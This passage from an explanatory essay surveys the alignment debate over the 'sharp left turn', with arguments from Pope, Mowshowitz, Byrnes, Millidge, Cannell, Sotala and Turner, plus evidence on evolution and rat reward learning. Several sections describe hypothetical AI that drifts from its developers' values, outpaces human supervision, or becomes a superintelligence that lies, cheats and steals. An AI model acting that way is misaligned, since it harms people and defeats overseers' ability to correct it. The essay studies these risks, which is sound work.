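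A developer who scores only the final result already gives up most of this advantage. The model may test dozens of ideas and discover why each one fails, but the training software receives only a single number at the end, so the update preserves little of what the model learned. This is a smaller version of the waste that Pope blames on evolution. Large-scale reinforcement learning therefore weakens his claim that modern training has no such reserve to release, although nothing suggests a billionfold reserve.

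### Two routes to rapid progress

Pope does not rule out a *fast takeoff*, a period in which AI abilities grow very quickly. This could happen if AI systems do AI research themselves. Better systems would then produce better research, and he expects progress to speed up markedly around the time AI contributes more to that research than people do. It could also happen if an AI seeks out training data that gives it new abilities. For example, an AI might improve at bioengineering by running and analysing its own experiments much faster than human scientists could. By 2026 developers were pursuing early forms of both approaches.

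Pope expects either route to be less abrupt than the human surge, because neither would suddenly release an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than the last. Developers could also study both routes on existing systems. He expects the gains to be narrower too. In his view, humans became so versatile by using science to gradually extend their "training data" to more subjects, and an AI would have to do the same.

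He also expects alignment methods to keep working as AI improves through the research route. He lists eight methods, including training on human ratings, and eleven recent improvements in AI capability, such as a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Some of the 88 combinations might need adjustment, but he expects none to fail catastrophically. The main exceptions are methods that depend on a model's internal structure, because a new design could make them obsolete. Pope did not test the combinations, but he urges others to pick pairs at random and measure how much they interfere. Good results would be encouraging, but people made all eleven improvements, and none of the improvements produced an AI that could study the alignment methods and look for ways around them.

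Pope considers the data route riskier because changing a language model's training data can alter its values, while changing the optimizer probably has little effect on how kind it is. The direct effect of new data is fairly predictable, since training a model to act in a certain way makes it more likely to act that way in similar situations. Pope is less sure what happens when each model trains on the outputs of the one before. He thinks the need for new experimental data would limit how far such a loop could go on its own.

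### Mowshowitz's reply and Pope's answer

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. This prompted Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, to publish *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argues that both of Pope's routes repeat what Pope says caused the human surge, which is people passing on knowledge. AI systems that improve AI training would be doing what people do when they work out how to train other people, and AI systems that look for better data would resemble adults preparing lessons for their children.

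In a comment on the reply, Pope called the similarity low for AI research and moderate for the search for data. He mainly argues that similarity is the wrong thing to measure, because the human surge needed both culture and a vast amount of learning that had been going to waste, and AI has something like the first but not the second. Mowshowitz thinks AI could speed up enormously without a reserve of wasted learning. Many copies of an AI as good as a human researcher, working at machine speed, might reach vast superintelligence within years. He considers that sharp enough, given that industrial civilization has lasted for centuries. Pope objects that a sharp left turn requires alignment to fail as well as rapid progress.

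Mowshowitz also disputes the three conditions. He sees no reason why an inner optimizer would have to be deliberate or obvious, or would need an advantage of billions when a smaller one might be enough. He adds that supervision might not help if it was too weak, and that selection did restrain culture when culture changed slowly. Monastic communities stayed limited in size because their members had no children. Pope replies that he was listing what a repeat *from the same cause* would require, not every way AI could become misaligned. On that reading, most of these objections fail, but an AI that avoids the three conditions is not necessarily safe.

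Mowshowitz and Pope also disagree about whether human history is evidence about AI. Mowshowitz argues that the actual history must be at least somewhat worrying, because everyone would find it reassuring about AI if civilization had taken millions of years to develop and people had deliberately pursued genetic fitness. Pope thinks such a history was nearly impossible. He argues that the human surge was almost certain to happen whether or not there is a general tendency towards sharp left turns, so it isn't evidence for or against one.

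Pope's conclusion depends on how confident he is in his own explanation. Suppose someone gives the general tendency a 20 per cent chance and believes it would make a human surge certain. If a surge was just as certain without it, as Pope holds, the fact that one happened leaves the estimate at 20 per cent. If a surge had only a 5 per cent chance without it, the estimate rises to 83 per cent. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that Pope is right, and otherwise accepts the 5 per cent figure, ends up at about 24 per cent. The history is then weak evidence for a sharp left turn, which is less than Yudkowsky and Soares claim but more than the "no evidence" of Pope's title. Pope devised his explanation after the event, so its fit with the history is a poor reason to be very sure of it.

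Pope applies similar reasoning to motives. Modern life has trained today's people from birth, so he treats them and their forager ancestors as products of separate training runs, not as one model that behaved well in training and went wrong after release. Mowshowitz finds this no more comforting. If an AI's motives depend so heavily on its data and training conditions, he thinks developers should worry, since they keep changing both as they build more capable systems. Pope asks what else an AI's alignment could depend on. His distinction weakens the comparison with a finished model that meets new situations, but a reward that worked in one training run could still produce different motives in the next.

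How far the data route could go depends on whether an AI can tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Pope describes a loop in which a model produces many answers, a judge picks out the best, and a new model trains on those. The loop works very well for chess, where the rules decide who won, and for mathematical proofs, which can be tested by a *verifier*, an outside check on whether an output is correct. Pope thinks it would soon stall in most other fields, because nobody has a reliable and easy way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better. Mowshowitz worries that before the loop stalls, each new model could inherit the judge's mistakes and make them worse.

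## The view that AI training resembles a human lifetime, not evolution

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training, and compares training to one person's learning over a lifetime. But he finds this less reassuring than Pope does, because he thinks the last 100,000 years of human history would be worrying even if natural selection had played no part in them.

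### The genome as training code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares human development with the development of a program that plays Pac-Man. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI roughly as versatile as a person.) He left evolution out because engineers do its work by writing the code. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) gives evolution a small role, shown in the last row of the table below.

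| In people | In an AI that plays Pac-Man |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running the player |
| Learning within a lifetime | The training run |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained player |
| Evolution | At most, an automated search over a few settings |

In a search over settings, a developer runs the same training code several times with, say, different numbers of layers, and keeps the version that works best.

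Byrnes accepts that automated search could help to build AGI, but he expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves. He rejects the forecast that AGI will be produced as natural selection produced the brain, with the search doing most of the design, nobody understanding how the resulting system learns, and the system then learning without further help from the search. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics rather than building generations of random machines and keeping the ones that flew best.

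Automated search works well for programs that are quick to run but too intricate for anyone to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms rest on a few general principles but can take weeks to run. If each trial required a year of learning about the world from scratch, Byrnes thinks a search would yield only dozens of bits of information in a reasonable time, enough to choose some settings but not to invent a new way of learning. One reader objected that researchers had already used evolutionary search to devise a standard learning method. MAML fits Byrnes's account better, since people wrote the inner loop's learning rule and the outer loop chose only its starting weights.

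Language models are harder to fit into this view, because their ability to learn from their input, called in-context learning, emerged from gradient descent and wasn't written by programmers. Byrnes conceded in 2021 that GPT-3, an early large language model, could learn in this way to some extent, but he doubted that such learning would go far enough for AGI. A model that has to answer questions about a biology textbook can either learn the answers by reading the book during the test or know them already. The more it knows beforehand, the less training rewards it for being good at learning. Byrnes called this the weakest part of his case, and accepted that if a model became generally capable through in-context learning, the comparison with evolution might be sound.

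He expected AGI to work more like a person, whose brain keeps changing while it solves a problem. Someone who could store nothing new, like an amnesiac, could hardly hold a conversation. In people, therefore, training never ends and there is no separate period of use.

### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

A group of mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even if nobody gives them new lessons. Byrnes attributes this kind of progress to generating ideas, selecting the better ones, and accumulating them so that new ideas build on those already selected. Boatbuilders, for instance, might try several hull shapes, copy the ones that stay afloat in rough water, and make their next changes to those.

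Natural selection has the same ingredients, in the form of mutation, differences in survival, and inheritance. Human culture has them too. Byrnes thinks that chimpanzees lack the full set, and that humans acquired it and then invented everything from the scientific method to condoms.

Byrnes argues that Pope's explanation of the human surge focuses on how well people transmit ideas and leaves out selection and accumulation. Language models also absorb many ideas, so Pope sees no reason to expect a jump. Byrnes replies that transmission without selection spreads nonsense as readily as knowledge, citing the misleading AI-generated pictures that fill search results. In January 2025 he judged that publicly available models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree, because people still had to decide which of a model's outputs should become part of its permanent knowledge.

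This helps with one difficulty in Pope's account. Early toolmakers could have passed on their skills reliably for over a million years without much improvement if they rarely selected better methods or built on them. But Byrnes does not explain when humans acquired the missing ingredients, or why it took so long. His 2021 post mentions one obstacle, which is that early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, and no reason to listen if nobody was sharing any.

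### Judgement without outside checks

Ideas can be selected by experiment or by judgement, which Byrnes calls discernment. An experiment tests an idea against new evidence, such as whether a boat sinks. A person using judgement tests it against what they already know, by asking whether it is plausible and consistent. Natural selection relies entirely on trial and error. Mathematicians rely almost entirely on judgement, since they built up their subject long before computer programs could check proofs.

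Most fields have no verifier to check an AI's work, so Pope expects self-training to stall there. Byrnes agrees that an AI must be able to tell its good work from its bad, but adds that this ability can improve too. People who spend years on mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are worth pursuing, even if no one else ever corrects them.

Pope also expects the supply of new experimental data to limit how fast an AI can improve itself. Byrnes thinks this badly underrates judgement about which experiments are worth doing and what their results mean. In any science, some researchers make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. Often the data they need has already been published, but nobody has analysed it properly.

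Byrnes imagines a cynic who replies that the fields without outside checks, such as moral philosophy and economics, are the ones that have made no progress for fifty years. He sees some truth in this but thinks it much too strong. A commenter on the post offers religion as a better example of the cynic's point, since the best predictor of people's religion is the one they were born into. Mathematics also suits Byrnes's argument unusually well, because a mathematician's mistake can lead to a contradiction that anyone can find on paper, whereas a mistaken theory of war may stay consistent until the battle. His example shows that people can make great progress without experiments in at least one field, but not that they can in every field.

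### The story of Ev

Byrnes illustrates what open-ended learning could do to an AI's motives with a story about a demigod called Ev. She designs humans 100,000 years ago to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them brains that learn throughout life and innate drives to guide the learning, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave much as fitness requires, and then leaves until 2025.

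Some of what she finds is familiar, since people still eat when they are hungry, avoid injury and enjoy sex. But she probably would not have predicted astrology, or that people would satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Some people alter her design by taking Ozempic to reduce their hunger, Adderall to change their attention, or hormonal contraceptives to prevent pregnancy. Men also do not bid their life savings to become sperm donors, as they might if they wanted reproductive fitness itself.

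Natural selection plays no part in this story, because Ev chose the drives deliberately and Byrnes stipulates that 5,000 generations are too few for people to evolve appreciably. Pope's point that selection wastes what each generation learns therefore does not affect the story. People's brains and drives stay the same while their discoveries keep changing what they can do. Byrnes calls this a *self-generated distribution shift*: a learner's own discoveries change its circumstances, giving it options it lacked when it was shaped.

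Let A₀ be the set of options in Ev's test environment, and let r(a) be how strongly her drives reward option a. She chose r so that the options in A₀ with the highest reward also served fitness. Discoveries then enlarge the set to A₁. The highest reward in A₁ is at least as high as before, but it may now come from an option outside A₀, such as fentanyl, that does nothing for fitness.

People do not always choose whatever would reward them most. Byrnes, for example, does not want to take cocaine. But he thinks that over long periods culture drifts towards things that satisfy innate drives more directly, such as ice cream, social media and virtual friends. Another commenter points out that societies sometimes correct this drift, as they did when smoking declined.

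Other species sometimes change their own surroundings, for example by digging burrows that gradually alter the soil, but usually the change comes from outside, such as a colder climate. Humans keep producing new changes, and Byrnes expects an AI with all three ingredients to do the same. Its abilities should survive the changes, because it can still test its plans against reality in new circumstances. Like Yudkowsky, he sees no comparable test of whether an outcome is good.

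Defenders of Ev's work say that humans have not died out, still have children and may one day settle other planets. Byrnes replies that nobody can say whether she succeeded, since several goals could have led her to the same design. If people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, she might be delighted or horrified. Either way she would be surprised, which matters to Byrnes because AI developers could be surprised in the same way, and some surprises might be disastrous.

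But surprising behavior need not be disastrous. People still avoid injury, although the dangers are now cars instead of predators. A commenter therefore expects that an AI with a strongly trained aversion to killing people might do many strange things without ever killing anyone. Another notes that Ev had only crude drives to use, whereas developers can train models on court judgments, philosophy and millions of accounts of how people felt about what happened to them. The story gives good reason to think that developers will fail to predict much of what a freely learning AI does, but much less reason to think that the AI will abandon the particular restraints they care about most.

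### Millidge's case that judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks alignment should carry over to new situations better than ability does. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, starts from a remark in a paper that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model it helps to train. A *reward model* is a network that scores another model's outputs, typically after learning from human ratings. He gives five reasons to expect this to hold more widely:

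- Reward models are often just a small extra layer on top of a large model, and they work well without much training effort.
- An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and avoid it. Uncertainty about how to achieve something has no such simple remedy.
- Checking is usually easier than producing, as with mathematical proofs.
- People seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one. Their troubles come mostly from not knowing what they want, or from not being able to get it.
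- Young children know what they like, even in new situations, long before they can bring it about.

The text that language models learn from is also full of human values, so Millidge expects models to acquire them with almost no extra effort. Byrnes, summarizing this view, says that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. If people can give an AI such preferences at all, those preferences can cover things nobody yet knows how to do.

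The argument is persuasive about what models can understand. The small size of reward models suggests that a model that already understands the world can easily learn human values. It is less clear that judging stays easy as problems get harder. A reader can check a proof line by line, but the effects of a new financial system may take decades to appear. A cautious AI could reject every unfamiliar option, but it would be of little use once its own discoveries had made most of its options unfamiliar. Millidge himself warns that an AI may find outcomes that its reward model wrongly scores highly, especially if the AI is more powerful than the reward model. He also says that he does not fully understand how to instil values in an agent.

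Instilling human values in a model is a separate problem from teaching it what they are. A con artist, for example, may understand other people's wishes well. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* similarly argues that the main obstacle isn't AIs misunderstanding what their supervisors want. Neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps a model keep acting intelligently in new situations but does less to keep it acting in line with human values.

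OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared the effects of training a model on "aligned" documents and on "misaligned" ones. The two versions differed in tests close to the training material, but in more distant, realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, their alignment scores were not substantially different. This is some evidence against expecting the method to instil values that hold everywhere. It does not show that abilities generalize further than alignment, and the effect of the misaligned documents faded too.

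### Whether people can supervise every turn of the loop

Ev did not check on her creations for 100,000 years. AI developers can supervise their systems far more closely, and much of the disagreement is about how closely. Byrnes accepts that there would be no sharp left turn in his sense if AIs always thought about things the same way as their supervisors and people kept correcting them at every step. People could then judge each new option the AI discovered before anything else happened. He thinks many optimists have this picture in mind because it is how people use language models today.

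Even with frequent checks, an AI may do a lot of thinking between them. If it thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a weekly review comes after the equivalent of almost two years of human thought. Developers could slow it down, but that would make it less valuable. Byrnes adds that an AI can't run a company unless it keeps working out things that nobody predicted.

He applies the same reasoning to plans for using AI to solve the alignment problem. He thinks AI tools might make alignment researchers 50 per cent more productive while people stay in charge. But he thinks a tenfold gain would require AIs that generate, select and accumulate ideas by themselves, so researchers would have to make such AIs safe before getting their help.

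A commenter suggests a compromise in which the AI describes what would happen under each plan and people choose. Byrnes replies that the AI must decide which consequences to mention and which comparisons to draw, and that these decisions already involve values. This is a serious problem for Millidge's argument, because people can judge an outcome well only if they know what it is. It doesn't always defeat the argument, since patients rely on doctors' explanations and can often find out later whether the advice was good. The danger is greatest when the results would come too late to correct a mistake.

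Close supervision would matter less if an AI's good motives survived without it. An AI studying protein shapes might be inventive only about proteins, without looking for new ways to satisfy its own drives. Soares argues that open-ended progress requires an AI to reflect on its own thinking, which would lead it to reconsider its goals too. Byrnes isn't sure he agrees. He thinks such reflection wouldn't be safe by default, but that making it safe isn't hopeless.

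He also doubts that obedience would be enough. Some governments knowingly fund research on dangerous viruses, though he thinks the risk far outweighs the benefit. An AI that obeyed these governments would help with that research, and one that questioned their wishes would need another source of guidance.

Developers could instead take a concept the AI has already learned, such as human flourishing, and try to make it the AI's explicit goal. Ev could not do this with fitness. One commenter finds the approach promising because concepts apply to new situations better than simple signals such as sweetness do. Byrnes leans towards pessimism, granting only that such a plan is not certain to end in human extinction, partly because nobody knows what happens to such a goal when an AI's understanding of the world changes repeatedly. Developers could also give AIs social and moral drives like those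 of people and accept whatever the AIs come to value. Byrnes points out that every generation entrusts the future to its children on roughly these terms.

### Why friendly language models do not reassure Byrnes

By early 2026, language-model agents could write substantial programs with little help, and many users found them friendly and obedient. Byrnes accepted that the agents were impressive and said they would probably have surprised him if he had made a forecast. But he did not regard their friendliness as evidence about the kind of AI that worries him most. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that unless someone invents new techniques, this kind of artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it, and will not care whether people live or die.

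Byrnes's reason is that abilities can come from two sources, imitation and choosing actions for their results. During pretraining, a language model learns to write what people tend to write in a given situation, so it picks up much of their ordinary decency along with their skills. Choosing actions for their results is what a child does when she avoids the stove after burning her hand, or a cook does when he puts on oven gloves because he foresees a burn. Byrnes thinks language models get most of their ability from imitation. He thinks reinforcement learning adds only a little pursuit of results, because a long attempt at a task provides very little information compared with pretraining.

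Imitation cannot help with knowledge that nobody has yet. Byrnes imagines AIs in a sealed data centre that spend a century creating new sciences. He thinks they would have to keep changing their weights and would need some standard for choosing which changes to keep. If they kept the changes that got results, he expects their decent habits to fade and the AIs to become increasingly ruthless. He expects mistakes to accumulate and make them less capable if they used some other standard.

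Byrnes doubts that language models could do this at all. *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues that a model with fixed weights cannot use its temporary activity to imitate a learner that changes its weights over millions of steps. A commenter replies that the model can leave itself written notes, for instance about how to handle a certain kind of bug. Such notes clearly help with a bug, but Byrnes is talking about whole new fields of knowledge, so an agent's success at tasks lasting hours or days does not settle the question. That scope also makes his claim difficult to test soon.

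A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* observes that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training, which should make Byrnes less confident that most of the models' ability comes from pretraining. The commenter adds that an optimist might expect a model that began by imitating people to keep human-like goals even as it learned to pursue results. Byrnes's prediction of ruthlessness depends on the pursuit of results eventually overwriting what the model learned by imitation, and he has no example of this happening over the long periods he describes.

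The human brain is an awkward case for Byrnes, because it too learns from results and plans ahead, yet most people are not ruthless. He attributes this to innate social drives, which make people care about their friends and want others to think well of them. He is trying to work out how these drives operate so that developers could build something similar into AI. He expects to have little time for this work once someone invents the right learning algorithm. People built all of civilization with one brain design that has barely changed since the Stone Age, and he thinks a comparable AI design could go from obscurity to superintelligence within a year or two.

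## The view that innate rewards still tie human learning to fitness

Byrnes thinks innate social drives keep most people from becoming ruthless. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, goes further. He thinks innate drives have kept human behaviour so close to what selection favours that the evolution of human intelligence was a success for alignment. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, and Kaj Sotala defend similar conclusions. They argue that other desires, such as those for food, sex and children, have had much the same effect as trying to spread one's genes, though none of them claims that most people set out to do that.

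### Eight billion people and the spread of a gene

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell judges the outcome by the number of copies of human genes. About 8 billion people are alive, compared with 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, so humans outnumber these close relatives by more than 25,000 to one. People have spent the last 10,000 years reshaping the world to get what their brains want. Cannell reasons that if those wants had been badly opposed to fitness, that effort should have reduced the population instead of multiplying it.

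He isn't troubled by couples who choose to have no children, because selection depends on some individuals leaving more descendants than others, and in many species only a small minority breed at all. The failure he has in mind is extinction, which would happen if a species became so clever that it stopped reproducing. He points out that nobody has found the ruins of an earlier civilization that ended this way. But a commenter observes that human-like intelligence may be so rare that it has arisen only once, in which case there would be no ruins to find even if such species usually died out.

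A more basic objection concerns the measure. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which need not make the species more numerous. TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous writer who argued with Cannell under his post and again in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), imagines a gene that slightly helps its carriers but slightly harms every member of the species, carriers included. Let p be the proportion of individuals that carry the gene, s the carriers' advantage, and d the harm to everyone once all of them carry it. The average number of surviving offspring, counted so that 1 keeps the population steady, might then be

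carriers: (1 + s)(1 − dp)

non-carriers: 1 − dp

The harm is the same for both, so it doesn't affect which of them leaves more offspring, and the gene spreads whenever s is above zero. If s is 0.05 and d is 0.2, the population shrinks by 16 per cent each generation once everyone has the gene. By Cannell's count selection has then failed, even though it has worked normally. A gene that every human carries has a frequency of 100 per cent whether there are 8 billion people or 8,000, so population size can't show whether people act in ways that favour their own genes over other people's.

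Cannell replies that a gene which ruins its species disappears with it, so selection between groups and species favours defences against such genes. He compares a species to a company, where competition among staff may produce most new ideas even though the company as a whole pursues profit. But a company's managers can promote people who raise profits, and nothing comparable favours a gene because it makes its species numerous. TekhneMakre's view that human brains were shaped mainly by selection within species is the standard one in biology, and it makes the population count a poor test.

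Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, uses a broader measure instead. She describes selection in its broadest sense as favouring whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By that standard, a humanity that spread to other galaxies would be doing astonishingly well, although she sees a large chance that it will destroy itself first. A commenter answers that surviving and expanding are useful for almost any goal, so a species might do both regardless of what it wanted. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping her argument offers reassurance about AI, because an AI that ignored its developers' wishes and spread across the galaxy would also be doing well by her standard.

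Cannell's optimism depends on there being many AIs. He argues that individual differences in goals tend to cancel out across a large population, so the population can serve fitness even when hardly any of its members do. He accepts that the comparison breaks down if one AI takes over the world. He likens this to a single medieval person gaining powerful magic, and puts the chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by human fitness at 50 to 90 per cent.

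### What birth rates add

Population also responds slowly to changes in behaviour. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide were having about 2.25 children each, roughly one fewer than in 1990. In more than half of countries the figure was below 2.1, the level that keeps a population steady where few children die. South Korea's rate in 2024 was about 0.75, which would make each generation little more than a third the size of the one before. The world's population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are having children, and the UN expects growth to continue until the 2080s. Cannell's count could therefore still look excellent for decades after people had stopped having enough children to replace themselves.

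Cannell refuses to treat a future collapse as evidence, since that would assume the failure his opponents are trying to prove. This is fair for extinction, but low fertility is already a fact, and it is most common in rich countries, where parents could afford to raise more children than almost any of their ancestors. TekhneMakre therefore compares what people do with what they could do if they were trying to spread their genes. For example, few men take much interest in donating sperm. Cannell answers that some men go to extraordinary lengths to donate, even committing crimes, and that selection acts on results whatever the reason for them. These donors show that a few people come close to pursuing fitness, but their rarity supports TekhneMakre's argument.

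Colin Shaw and Daniel Longman reach the opposite conclusion from Cannell. They argue that industrial life has severely damaged human survival and reproduction over the last 300 years, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Mismatch of bodies and brains* (2025). The population has grown more than tenfold in that time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about survival, but recent birth rates fit the claim about reproduction much better.

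Several of Cannell's readers expect selection to correct the decline, because people who want large families will leave more descendants. Suppose 5 per cent of a population have three surviving children per couple and the rest have 1.5. If children marry within their group and copy their parents' family size, the first group will make up 63 per cent of the population after five generations. That is very fast for selection, but at 26.9 years per generation it still takes about 135 years. It is also doubtful that children will copy their parents. Another reader points out that such groups probably differ more in culture than in genes, so outside influence can change them long before selection does.

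### Wanting children among other things

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits, and that which traits it favours keeps changing. When soot blackened English industrial cities, dark moths survived better than light ones because birds found them harder to see. When the air became cleaner, light moths did better again. On this account, fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) takes a similar position on four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and concludes that the basic theory of evolution can be stated without the word "fitness".

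A reader objects that the changes in moth colour were not arbitrary. Each time, selection favoured whichever colour helped moths to survive and reproduce, so "selection for survival and reproduction" describes the process better than "selection for a colour". This is a good objection about moths, but it does not affect Sotala's point that selection gave people many separate desires, which they still have.

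Three of these desires concern reproduction directly: the desires for sex, for having children, and for looking after them. Sotala stresses that the desire for sex was never enough, because a baby dies unless somebody wants to keep it alive. He disputes Yudkowsky's claim that contraception broke the link between human desires and fitness, since people limited their families long before modern contraceptives. Drawing on *The Anthropology of Childhood*, he reports that the Aché, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. In one study of the Ayoreo in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp and keep feeding them until well into their teens, have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work early. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other things, and that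 modern people may simply be striking a balance closer to that of foragers.

This is strong evidence that choosing to have fewer children is not new, but it doesn't show that the choice serves fitness as well as it used to. A forager who gives up one baby may save an older child, whereas a couple with a comfortable income who stop at one child could usually have another without endangering the first. The reader who raised the objection about moths also thinks it likely that even foragers had enough children to replace themselves.

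Sotala also cites a 2022 poll in which 78 per cent of people had children or wanted them. He reasonably takes this as a sign that the desire for children is still common. But a common desire can still be too weak to sustain the birth rates it once did. If 78 per cent of women had two children each and the rest had none, the average would be only 1.56 children per woman.

In a later exchange, he distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weaker one, that a desire persists when its consequences change, so there is no guarantee that it will keep serving its original purpose. He rejects the stronger one, that behaviour will then depart from its original purpose so far as to be unrecognizable. His critic replies that the weaker version is enough to justify a warning about AI. That is true of a warning that things could go wrong, but a forecast that they probably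 will go badly wrong requires something closer to the stronger version.

### How innate rewards shape learned wants

Decades after birth, genes can still influence what a person wants, including the desires Sotala lists. They do so largely through two old parts of the brain, the brainstem and the hypothalamus. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord, and the hypothalamus, just above it, monitors such things as temperature, water and energy. Circuits in both regions, wired largely according to the genome, combine signals from the body and the senses into innate rewards.

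These rewards affect learning partly through neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. In the standard account, dopamine neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. The difference is the *reward prediction error*, written δ:

δ = r − V

V ← V + αδ

Here r is the reward received, V is the reward the brain expected, and α sets how fast the expectation changes. Suppose a child tastes honey for the first time, expecting nothing. If the taste is worth 1 and α is 0.2, her expectation rises to 0.2. After ten tastes it is about 0.89, and the honey hardly surprises her. Longer versions of the rule pass value back to earlier events, so she comes to want the jar, then the shop that sells it, and eventually the money to buy it, even though her genes contain no rule about shops or money.

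Bodily needs such as hunger change the value of r. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, food gives more pleasure to a hungry person, water to a thirsty one and warmth to a cold one, and cues that predict these things can become more attractive too. Pain supplies a negative r. People born unable to feel it often burn or bite themselves badly, even after others have warned them, so knowing about danger is a poor substitute for feeling pain. Researchers understand the circuits behind social drives much less well. Newborn babies prefer to look at simple face-like patterns, which may be one way a crude innate signal starts the process of becoming attached to particular people.

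The innate reward circuitry may be simple compared with the desires that develop from it. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the circuitry would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. That difference would help explain how genes can steadily influence human desires without determining most of their content.

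### Rats, poison and salt

Innate signals also affect what an animal can easily learn. In an experiment that John Garcia and Robert Koelling published in 1966, rats drank sweet water while their licking set off lights and noise. Some of the rats then received electric shocks, and others became ill after exposure to X-rays. Garcia (1981) recalls that the shocked rats later avoided bright, noisy water but not sweet water, while the rats that had been ill avoided sweet water but not lights and noise. Both groups had met both kinds of cue, so a rule that linked every cue equally well to every punishment could not explain the difference.

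Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia's group then repeated the test with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, while illness made them avoid a particular taste. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* says that the original experiment lacked important controls but that later research supplied them. Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when the illness follows four to six hours later. Researchers have not found other kinds of association that form after such a long delay.

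The bias suits an animal whose food sometimes contains poison. It also shows the limits of innate guidance, because the sweetness had nothing to do with the X-rays. The rats drew the conclusion that had usually been right for their ancestors, and they had no way to tell that this case was different.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether an innate need could override what an animal had learned. They briefly inserted a metal lever into a rat's cage before giving the rat a solution as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats of sodium, which the animals had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had not yet tasted the strong salt while short of sodium.

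The simple learning rule predicts the reverse. Every earlier pairing had been unpleasant, so V for the lever should have been negative, and it could rise only after the rat had tasted the salt again and liked it. The rats must have retained a link between the lever and saltiness while their need for sodium changed what saltiness was worth. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this kind of change by adding a measure of bodily need to reinforcement learning. In a simplified version,

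r = D(before) − D(after)

where D is how far the body's sodium is from its ideal level. If the ideal is 10 and a mouthful adds 2, a rat already at 10 moves away from the ideal and gets a reward of −2. A rat at 5 moves closer to it and gets +2.

Recordings from rats' brains fit this view. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt lowered the activity of dopamine neurons below its usual level in rats with enough sodium. In sodium-depleted rats, it produced peaks larger than those the researchers had previously seen for sugar.

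Salt is an especially useful test because, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out, laboratory animals almost never run short of it. These rats had never experienced a shortage, but their ancestors had, and the rats inherited a response to it. That response immediately controlled something they had learned for themselves. This is the best evidence here for the view that genes retain some control over learned behaviour. However, it covers only needs that ancestral animals also had, and a rat with a lever has far fewer ways to satisfy a need than a person with access to medicines.

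### Why the genome cannot readily specify a desire for fitness

The lever became attractive because it predicted saltiness, which the tongue has receptors to detect. No sense organ detects fitness, so for a gene to make people want fitness itself, it would have to build a circuit that recognized when someone was thinking about fitness.

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that such a circuit would be very hard to build. He thinks people form most of their concepts in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, whose detailed connections depend on learning. The idea of death, for example, probably isn't stored in the same neurons in any two people, so a gene can't specify in advance which neurons to connect to fear. But the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye develop in predictable places, so a gene could help build a circuit that rewards the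 sight of a cute face. Turner compares the genome's position to that of a developer who wants an AI to value trees but can't know before training where in the network the idea of a tree will form.

Turner cites people born blind in reply to the suggestion that concepts end up in predictable places relative to simpler ones, such as edges and shapes. The brains of people born blind develop a very different layout, so a circuit connected to the place where sighted people represent the idea of a person would miss that idea in a blind person's brain, yet blind people also care about others.

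A critic of the essay suggests a less direct route. The thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off old bodily responses, such as a racing heart, and the newer parts of the brain learn to predict those responses. Concepts that matter for survival would then become connected to innate circuits without any gene having to locate them. Turner accepts that his essay should have said more about this, but asks for evidence that it works for abstract ideas. He estimated an 8 per cent chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought, and later lowered the estimate to 3 per cent.

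The salt experiment partly supports the critic, since the rats' need for salt affected their response to a learned cue through the taste that the cue predicted. The same mechanism could connect the idea of one's children to innate rewards, because children have faces, voices and smells. It is much harder to see how this could work for fitness, which has no characteristic smell or feeling and which hardly anybody had thought of until recently.

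### How reward and fitness come apart

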